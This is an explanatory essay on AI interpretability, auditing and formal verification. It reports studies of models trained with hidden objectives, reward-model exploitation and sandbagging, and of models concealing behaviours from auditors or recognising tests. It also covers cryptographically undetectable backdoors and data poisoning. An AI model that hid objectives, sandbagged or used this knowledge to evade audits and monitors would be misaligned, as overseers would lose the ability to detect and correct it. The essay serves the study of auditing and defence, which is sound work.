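In most methods, the researcher runs the network on a collection of texts or pictures, records the activations, and uses them to make a claim about what some part of the network does. In the simplest case, a person or an AI looks at the inputs that activate one neuron most strongly and describes what they share. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect from the activations whether the network has registered some fact. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing. Circuit tracing produces a diagram of which neurons or patterns influenced which others on a particular prompt.

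A description based only on what activates a neuron could reflect a coincidence, so researchers test it by intervening on the network. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the explanation is that one group of neurons represents Texas. If a researcher replaces that group's activations with those from a prompt about California, the answer should change to "Sacramento". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small groups of neurons for the steps in answering such questions, and could change the model's answers by adjusting those neurons. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject.

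Even interventions can mislead. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that a standard analysis linked to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar results for neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods can all produce plausible explanations of an untrained network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing each explanation with explicit alternatives, as a statistician would.

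### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high ratings from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first taught it about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other flaws on the list, which it had not been rewarded for exploiting.

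Four teams who knew nothing of this had up to three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. Because all three had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. When Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent, the agent found the objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining many parallel investigations raised that to 42%.

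Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to confess when asked. An AI investigator then tried different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only prompt the model, especially those in which another AI writes many varied prompts. Tools for reading the activations sometimes helped, but several that produced good evidence by themselves did not make the investigator more successful. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it.

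In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave investigators five models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The investigators could inspect activations and retrain the models, but they couldn't reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been.

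An auditor who has the model from before its last round of training can look for what changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron with their earlier versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the later training had added. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a test of the model's answers could easily miss this.

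An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds something. Suppose one model in five has a hidden objective, and an audit finds it 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has one is

(0.2 × 0.58) / (0.2 × 0.58 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

An audit that succeeded 75% of the time would bring it down to about 6%. Researchers measured these success rates on behaviours they had planted, so they could check the results. Nobody knows the rate for objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training.

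### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest supplier can use cryptography to give a network a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger. Anyone with the secret key can get the label they want by slightly altering almost any input. A test is efficient, roughly, if its running time doesn't become unmanageable as the problem grows. An exhaustive search could still find the backdoor, but it would take too long to finish.

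The first of the paper's two main theorems is that testers who can run the network but not see inside it have essentially no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. The theorem covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already depends on.

In the second theorem, the testers also have all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers base new encryption standards on closely related assumptions. The theorem is much narrower than the first, because it covers only one way of training a network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the output layer. Language models aren't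 trained this way. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the result to deep networks and language models, but they needed a considerably stronger assumption, and the supplier has to deliberately scramble the finished network.

The second theorem also limits fast network verifiers. A sound verifier can't certify a backdoored network as robust, because a slight change to almost any input can change the label the network gives it. If a fast, sound verifier certified the honest networks, it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which no efficient method can do, by the theorem. Such a verifier therefore has to return "don't know" on honest networks of this type too.

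The first theorem applies equally to conventional software, since the xz backdoor responded only to messages signed with the attacker's key. But investigators could find that code by reading it, and even the changes in Thompson's compiler are present in its binary. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006, is a closer parallel to the second theorem. Its method was public and fairly short, but it relied on two fixed constants, whereas a large network has billions of weights. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the generator's output. Nobody could tell from the constants whether such a secret existed, and NIST eventually withdrew the generator.

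One reply to the theorems is that a user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, using ideas from older work on programs that correct their own errors. The simplest case is a task whose right answers satisfy f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), in arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed limit. Suppose the supplier's network h is right on 99% of random inputs. Instead of asking for h(x), the user picks a random r and computes

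h(x + r) − h(r)

If both answers are right, the result is f(x). Each input is random on its own, so an attacker who chose x has almost no chance of getting a trigger through, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of r and taking the most common result makes errors even rarer. The method doesn't require inspecting the weights, but it depends on a known mathematical pattern in the right answers. Nobody knows such a pattern for "is this request dangerous?", and there is no obvious way to add random text to a prompt and subtract its effect from the answer.

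The other reply is to control the training. In the second theorem, the dishonest supplier interferes only with the random numbers used in training. Cryptographers guard against rigged constants by taking them from a source that nobody controls, such as the digits of pi. A developer could likewise take the random numbers from a public source of this kind and keep a record that lets someone else repeat the training. That would rule out this attack, though the training data would need protection as well. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters.

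### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers who agree on how a network works may still disagree about whether the explanation is complete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024): anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about it with less effort than trying every input. The team trained 151 small transformers to return the largest number in a short list, which had four numbers from 0 to 63 in the main experiments.

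A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged about 99.9%.

The shorter proofs use what the researchers had learned about the weights. Each network has one attention head, a component that forms a weighted average of information from every position in the list. The head gives much more weight to larger numbers and passes the average on to the output, so the network usually outputs the largest number. A mix of smaller numbers can't distort the average more than the most harmful of them would if it filled all their places. A proof therefore needs to consider only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and one other. If the network gets all the relevant lists of this kind right, it also gets lists with more values right.

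A still shorter proof replaces the exact attention weights with a simple approximation and a limit on how wrong the approximation can be.

| Proof | Combinations of numbers considered | Accuracy proved (average, approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 64⁴, or 16.8 million | 99.9% |
| At most three different values | of the order of 64³, or 262,000 | 98% |
| With approximate attention weights | of the order of 64², or 4,100 | 83% |

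All three bounds hold for the same networks, but the shorter proofs can't rule out some errors that never happen. Saving computation matters more for longer lists. There are about 10^18 lists of ten numbers, far too many to try, while the computation needed for the second method still grows mainly with the cube of the number of possible values.

The third proof loses so much accuracy because it has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an approximation leaves a hundred small errors, each of at most 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel and add up to around 0.1. Unless it can be shown that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues see the buildup of such patternless errors as a central obstacle to using the method on larger networks, where the errors from one layer feed into the next.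 Their own networks have fewer than 10,000 weights.

In a follow-up, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They used their explanation of how these networks work to construct a proof that ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. When they tried to build proofs on explanations from earlier papers, they got no useful guarantee. These attempts revealed gaps in the explanations that the earlier papers' supporting experiments had not revealed.

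The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gives up proof so that its methods can apply more widely. It wants to use the structure of a network's weights to estimate how often the network will fail, without proving that small errors can't all add up. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would watch training to detect each piece of structure as the network acquires it, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the network to lower the estimate. They wouldn't need an example of the failure. Winer presents this as a hope, and many of the parts it needs don't exist yet. The estimate could also be badly wrong if the developers missed the structure behind a rare failure.

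### The neuron findings of autumn 2026

Proofs and estimates of this kind both require a person or program to find structure in the weights. For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong place to look. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image recogniser Inception v1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

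In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. Some neurons in language models seem mixed because they started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. A neuron's output in these models can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these as two separate poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how weak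 an activation must be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second AI used these descriptions to predict which passages would make a neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing those passages from random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated jobs.

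Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Across their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They worked in an Anthropic fellowship, separately from Goodfire, so the two groups' agreement is good evidence that neurons are easier to describe than researchers had believed.

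A full audit needs much more than that. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so if the estimate holds throughout the model, the unexplained 2% to 4% would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. *The Interpretability Illusion*, an essay about what sparse autoencoders similarly leave unexplained, warns that a deceptive model could do its hidden reasoning in whatever part the tools don't explain. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things, since someone can know what each neuron detects without knowing what millions of them do together.

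The measurements also barely reflect rare behaviour. A backdoor that matters in one conversation in a million hardly affects average prediction error, so an experimenter could delete the neurons responsible and see almost no change. The judge's 95% accuracy is also less useful when a neuron rarely fires. If the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every real case it finds. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it.

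Larger models also use more neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if each model's prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An auditor with a correct label for each neuron would still have to work out how 286,000 of them combined to produce one token. A dangerous answer might come from individually harmless neurons, such as some for chemistry facts and others for putting instructions in order.

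The neuron findings are useful for narrower tasks. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Two of the largest interpretability teams have turned towards such uses. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reading their activations may be the only way to monitor that reasoning.

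### The case against requiring an open box

Some researchers think full understanding is the wrong thing to ask for. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that looking inside a model provides useful evidence, but argue that it shouldn't decide whether people may use the model. A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's brain. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They propose that regulators authorise each use of an AI separately, on six conditions:

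- Most real use falls within the authorised purpose.
- Someone can check the outputs independently.
- The operator monitors for failures after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible.
- People affected can get reasons and appeal.
- There are rules, set in advance, for withdrawing the system.

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and documented, and 0 if it isn't. A system's overall score is its lowest score on any condition, so a system that meets five conditions but has no appeal procedure scores 0.

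The best evidence for authorising AI uses one by one is a field experiment with management consultants. AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one complex task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it. They couldn't have learned which task to avoid from a general statement that the model was safe or well understood.

Konrad and colleagues' evidence against relying on interpretability is weaker. In one clinical setting, researchers could detect hazards in a model's activations 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected them. Konrad and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding may not lead to better behaviour. But someone who checked only the outputs would have missed those hazards, so the same result is a reason to monitor activations. They also cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents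 for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a plan to study the device's performance after release. That shows a need for better monitoring, but it also suggests that regulators don't yet provide the kind of supervision that the comparison with surgeons depends on.

The comparison with surgeons also fails when a model can recognise a test. Examiners can usually assume that a surgeon who operates well under supervision will operate similarly afterwards. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can tell tests from real use, and propose using a wider variety of independent evaluators. That helps if the evaluators' tests have different weaknesses, but not if the model recognises all the tests. A surgeon's mistakes also affect only that surgeon's patients, whereas all copies of a model have the same weights and can fail in the same way at the same time.

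Their scoring measures whether a check exists, so two systems can both score 1 for independent checking even if one check catches 99% of errors and the other catches half. In credit or hiring decisions, an operator can learn how good a check is from appeals and later results, and can correct most mistakes. But a model with access to a power grid might do its worst damage the first time it fails, before anyone has used the rules for withdrawing it.

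## Designing from theory before building

Anyone who inspects a finished network has to look for reasons that nobody wrote down. Engineers can avoid this problem by working out why a design is safe before they build it. They may derive a program and its proof together, one step at a time, or try to settle the design by theory alone before there is anything to run. The 2022 post by rwallace favoured the first approach and rejected the second. Both have had successes, but theory worked out in advance is reliable only if its assumptions about the world are correct.

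### Deriving a program from its proof

In a 1972 lecture, Dijkstra advised programmers to let "correctness proof and program grow hand in hand" rather than write a program first and look for a proof afterwards.

Suppose the task is to raise a number a to the power b, where b is a whole number from zero up. The programmer starts with an invariant, before writing any code:

result × xⁿ = a^b

Setting result to 1, x to a and n to b makes the equation true. If n ever reaches 0, then xⁿ is 1 and result is the answer. The loop therefore has to lower n without breaking the equation. When n is odd, the programmer can move one factor of x into result. When n is even, squaring x and halving n leaves xⁿ unchanged. That gives the program:

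```
result = 1;  x = a;  n = b
while n > 0:
    if n is odd:
        result = result * x
        n = n - 1
    else:
        x = x * x
        n = n / 2
```

Every line comes from the equation, so writing the program also completes its proof. The program is also fast. For b = 1,000,000 it needs 26 multiplications, while the obvious method needs almost a million.

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial developed the B method, which applies this idea to large systems. Engineers first write an abstract model that states only what must be true, such as that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then replace vague steps with definite ones, so "choose any free section" might become "go through the sections in order and take the first free one". For each replacement, a tool generates statements that the engineers must prove, for example that the new step always picks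 a section the old one allowed. When every step is definite, a program translates the model into ordinary code.

Engineers used the B method for the safety-critical software of Paris Métro line 14, a driverless line that opened in 1998, and later for the shuttle at Roissy airport. Abrial published these figures in 2007:

| | Métro line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
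| Lines of code in the Ada language | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Statements to prove | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months spent on those | 7.1 | 4.6 |

According to Abrial, nobody found a bug in line 14's proved software after the team finished the proofs, either in testing or in nine years of service. People had to do only a small share of the proof work because the engineers had chosen a design that was easy to prove. The engineers could also draw on long experience of what a safe railway requires. The proofs assumed that those requirements were correct. They also assumed that the computers worked, so the designers added separate checks to detect hardware faults.

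### Theories that were right, and theories that left something out

An algorithm designed from theory alone can be correct long before a machine exists to run it. Around 300 BC, Euclid described how to find the largest number that divides two others. For 1,071 and 462, you divide the larger by the smaller and keep the remainder, 147. Dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. The method works because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the remainder, and any number that divides 462 and the remainder also divides 1,071. Computers have run the method without anyone having to correct it. It also avoids the overflow that broke binary search, because the remainders never exceed the original numbers.

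Theory did less well with a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. It was meant to let two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that person can read. Once Alice and Bob know each other's keys, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
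2. Bob returns her number with a new one of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only the intended recipient could have read each number, so Alice and Bob each seem to have good evidence that the other is there. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in a logic they had designed for the purpose, and derived the expected conclusions.

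Gavin Lowe published an attack on the protocol in 1995, 17 years after it appeared. Alice starts a session with Mallory, a dishonest user of the same network. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him. Bob replies with a number encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply but passes it to Alice, who thinks it came from Mallory. She sends the number back encrypted for Mallory, who decrypts it, encrypts it for Bob and sends it to him. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice.

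The 1989 derivation was logically valid, but it assumed that the participants were honest, and Mallory was a legitimate but dishonest user. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice would notice that the reply hadn't come from Mallory. A model checker found the attack on a small version of the original protocol and found none on the repaired one. Lowe then proved by hand that checking the small version was enough.

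Most theories of programs leave out the way a processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and running ahead. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit this behavior. In one form of Spectre, a program checks that a position lies inside a table before reading the entry there, and an attacker supplies a position outside the table. The processor guesses that the check will pass, reads a secret byte and uses its value to choose the next address to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker then times a read from each of 256 possible addresses, and the fast one reveals the byte. Meltdown used a similar method to read the operating system's own memory on many Intel processors.

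In these attacks, every instruction finishes with the result that the processor's manual specifies, so a proof based on the manual is still correct but doesn't cover the leak. Processors had used speculative execution since the 1990s, and Paul Kocher had shown in 1996 that timing could reveal cryptographic keys, so the ingredients of the attacks were already known. Researchers added speculative execution to their models and built tools to look for such leaks only after someone had found the attacks.

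Euclid's definitions covered everything that could affect his results about whole numbers. A theory of safe AI would have to cover complications that don't arise with whole numbers, such as dishonest people and computer caches.

### Highly reliable agent design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to develop such a theory before advanced AI existed. In a programme called "highly reliable agent design", its researchers sought a complete mathematical account of how an ideal system should reason and make decisions, regardless of how much computation this would require. They asked how a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself, and how it should choose when copies of it face the same choice. They also asked how it could trust a successor with more computing power, and how confident it should be in a mathematical statement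 that it hasn't had time to prove or refute.

*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A share in the statement "the millionth digit of pi is 7" pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the probability. If a share in a statement and a share in its opposite together cost 90 cents, a trader can buy both and be sure of a 10-cent profit. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

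Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can calculate such prices and that the resulting probabilities behave sensibly. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of a bet that a particular digit is 7 settles near 10 cents until the algorithm has had time to work out that digit. But the algorithm has to consider more and more trading strategies and search for prices that defeat all of them in combination. This calculation always finishes, but it takes far too long for practical use.

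Nate Soares defended working out the theory first in a 2015 post for MIRI, which he then led. He argued that someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power isn't ready to write a practical program for it. His example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching every line of play. No real computer could finish that search, and it took another 46 years to get to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion.

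For AI, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter, with robots and laboratories, whose task is to make as much diamond as possible. If the task were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, programmers would know in principle how to write the program. The computer could try every program up to some length as a theory of the box, keep those that fit its observations, and take the actions they predict will score best. It would not need to look inside the theories. But to make diamond, it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody could write a program that did this, even for a computer of unlimited power.

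Soares also cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits worked as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated circuit board without radio waves would not have revealed this. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a proof based on the same simulated board would not have revealed the behavior either.

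Soares's comparison with probability theory supports designing from theory better than Shannon's success with chess does, because chess, like arithmetic, has complete rules. Philosophers and mathematicians ran into paradoxes about chance for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Engineers now use those foundations routinely, although nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner.

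In 2017 the head of technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder that had given MIRI a grant, published a sceptical assessment. It accepted that basic science often pays off unpredictably and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But it found no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to prevent or repair a fault in a real AI system. It estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build safe advanced AI, or about 10% after allowing for what other research might achieve.

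Later events mostly support the doubts. The most capable systems today are trained networks, and nobody derived them from a theory of ideal reasoning. In 2024 MIRI gave priority to policy and public communication, and its team working on this theory left. The theory may still help people specify what a safe system should do, but it hasn't given them a method for building one.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

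Some researchers have proposed a more modest use of theory. Instead of describing an ideal mind, they would describe the part of the world that an AI can affect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
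- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

Take a warehouse robot that must never hit an obstacle, which is the specification. The world model says that the robot moves at no more than 2 metres per second, that its brakes respond within 0.1 seconds and then slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second, and that obstacles stand still. The distance it needs to stop is at most

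speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.1 + 4 / 4 = 1.2 metres

If the software always brakes when an obstacle comes within 1.5 metres, a verifier can prove that the robot will stop in time, however it chooses its route. But on a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic guarantees. The specification may limit the probability of harm, and the world model may include uncertainty about how the world works. The verifier then has to show that the probability of harm stays below the limit under every possibility the model allows. If the model included wet floors, the robot would have to brake earlier or drive more slowly.

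The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for "provably safe systems" in a 2023 paper. Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* that a harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, because no AI can break those laws however intelligent it is. Their plan starts with hardware that checks a proof before it runs any code. The hardware could also stop working outside a certain area or after a certain date, and would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. They would build other dangerous machines in the same way, including DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

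### ARIA's change of plan

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple designed the programme and led it until 2026. The original plan, from early 2024, was for advanced AI to do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would check a proof that an action was safe before letting the AI take it.

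In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved so quickly that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills without the programme's help. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million saved went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI instead.

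ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as grids and factories. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it has. Its applications work now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections over the public internet between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

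ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory projects still under way on certifying AI agents and on models that combine several kinds of uncertainty. Other theory projects, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety, have closed. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because of its urgency and faster feedback. Software is also the area where a world model is easiest to write, because engineers designed the machines it describes. The change of plan is therefore consistent with what critics had argued about areas where a world model is harder to write.

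### Biology and the signed sequence

Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both proposals in 2024, and Omohundro answered at length. Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or society to express in symbols. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This guaranteed that the software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

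Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. To predict what a new virus would do, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, compares the proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

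Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed to work out which DNA sequences are safe. In their proposal, a biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them digitally, and the synthesiser would refuse anything unsigned. Engineers would design the machine so that they could prove it refuses unsigned sequences. He gives the same answer to people who cite the halting problem.

This is a good answer for the synthesiser, since "makes only signed sequences" requires no biology. It only partly addresses Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which also discusses proving that the risk from a given sequence stays below a limit. The board still has to answer the biological question, and must also consider whether someone could join several approved fragments into something dangerous.

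Omohundro also disputes that engineers must simulate a system to prove things about it. For a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Since the first term can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight bounces. If E is 4 and k is 2, the limit is 2. The proof covers all future time in one line, just as a loop invariant covers every round. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a brain or a large network has any such simple conserved quantity, and nobody has found one.

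Omohundro uses bridges as an example. Engineers have reliable rules for designing them, and a proof assistant could check that an AI's bridge design follows every rule. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol worked in much the same way, by exploiting a case that the theory had left out. Checking the rules would still catch honest mistakes, but it would give much less protection against a designer searching for gaps.

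### Harm elsewhere

A specification is hardest to write when the harm happens outside the system. One commenter on Dickson's criticism gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to an online database and triggers an unknown bug in it. A proof that the program "causes no harm elsewhere" would need an exact description of every system the program might reach, including bugs nobody has found.

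Omohundro would protect the database instead. If its makers prove that no sequence of requests can corrupt it, it doesn't matter which program sends them. This replaces a requirement about the whole world with one about each machine. But people would have to replace or verify nearly all the software they depend on. Omohundro accepts that the transition would be very hard and expects most of it to happen only after serious AI attacks.

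The same approach doesn't work for people. Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer won't help spread misinformation. The answer might end up in a speech or a private email, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Omohundro suggests designing social mechanisms that resist manipulation, such as signed records of where data came from. Such records could show that a photograph is authentic, but not that a reader will draw the right conclusion from it.

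### The weights

Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is that verifiers can't usefully handle even a small language model, because of its size and the rounding in its arithmetic. Omohundro agrees that proofs about the weights of such models aren't practical. In his plan, the model can calculate by any method but must supply a proof with each proposed action, and a simple checker must accept the proof before the action goes ahead.

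Hatfield-Dodds also considers a plan to use AI only as a tool that writes verified software. Ordinary software is unlikely to match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would keep using neural networks for those tasks. It is also easy to turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and connecting the answers to a robot. Omohundro answers that the infrastructure should refuse any action that comes without a proof. That would restrain an agent only where its victims had installed such checks, and a model running on a private computer need not pass them.

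### What cheaper proof changes

In 2024 Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with such problems only once it was superintelligent, if at all. That prediction has already proved wrong for software, where AI agents have since written the proofs about 123 open-source libraries, the xv6 kernel and Signal's encryption code. Now that proofs are easier to produce, Omohundro's plan to replace vulnerable software is much more realistic, which partly addresses the objection about harm elsewhere when the target is a computer. It is also easier to prove that a synthesiser's software checks signatures.

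A proof search can find only what follows from the model it is given. Omohundro argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system is really safe, a proof of its safety exists, but the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from the axioms. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics and opens a dangerous valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms can't prove this. Few engineers would build such a program. A much more common failure is a world model that omits a fact on which safety depends, and a faster prover can't supply that fact.

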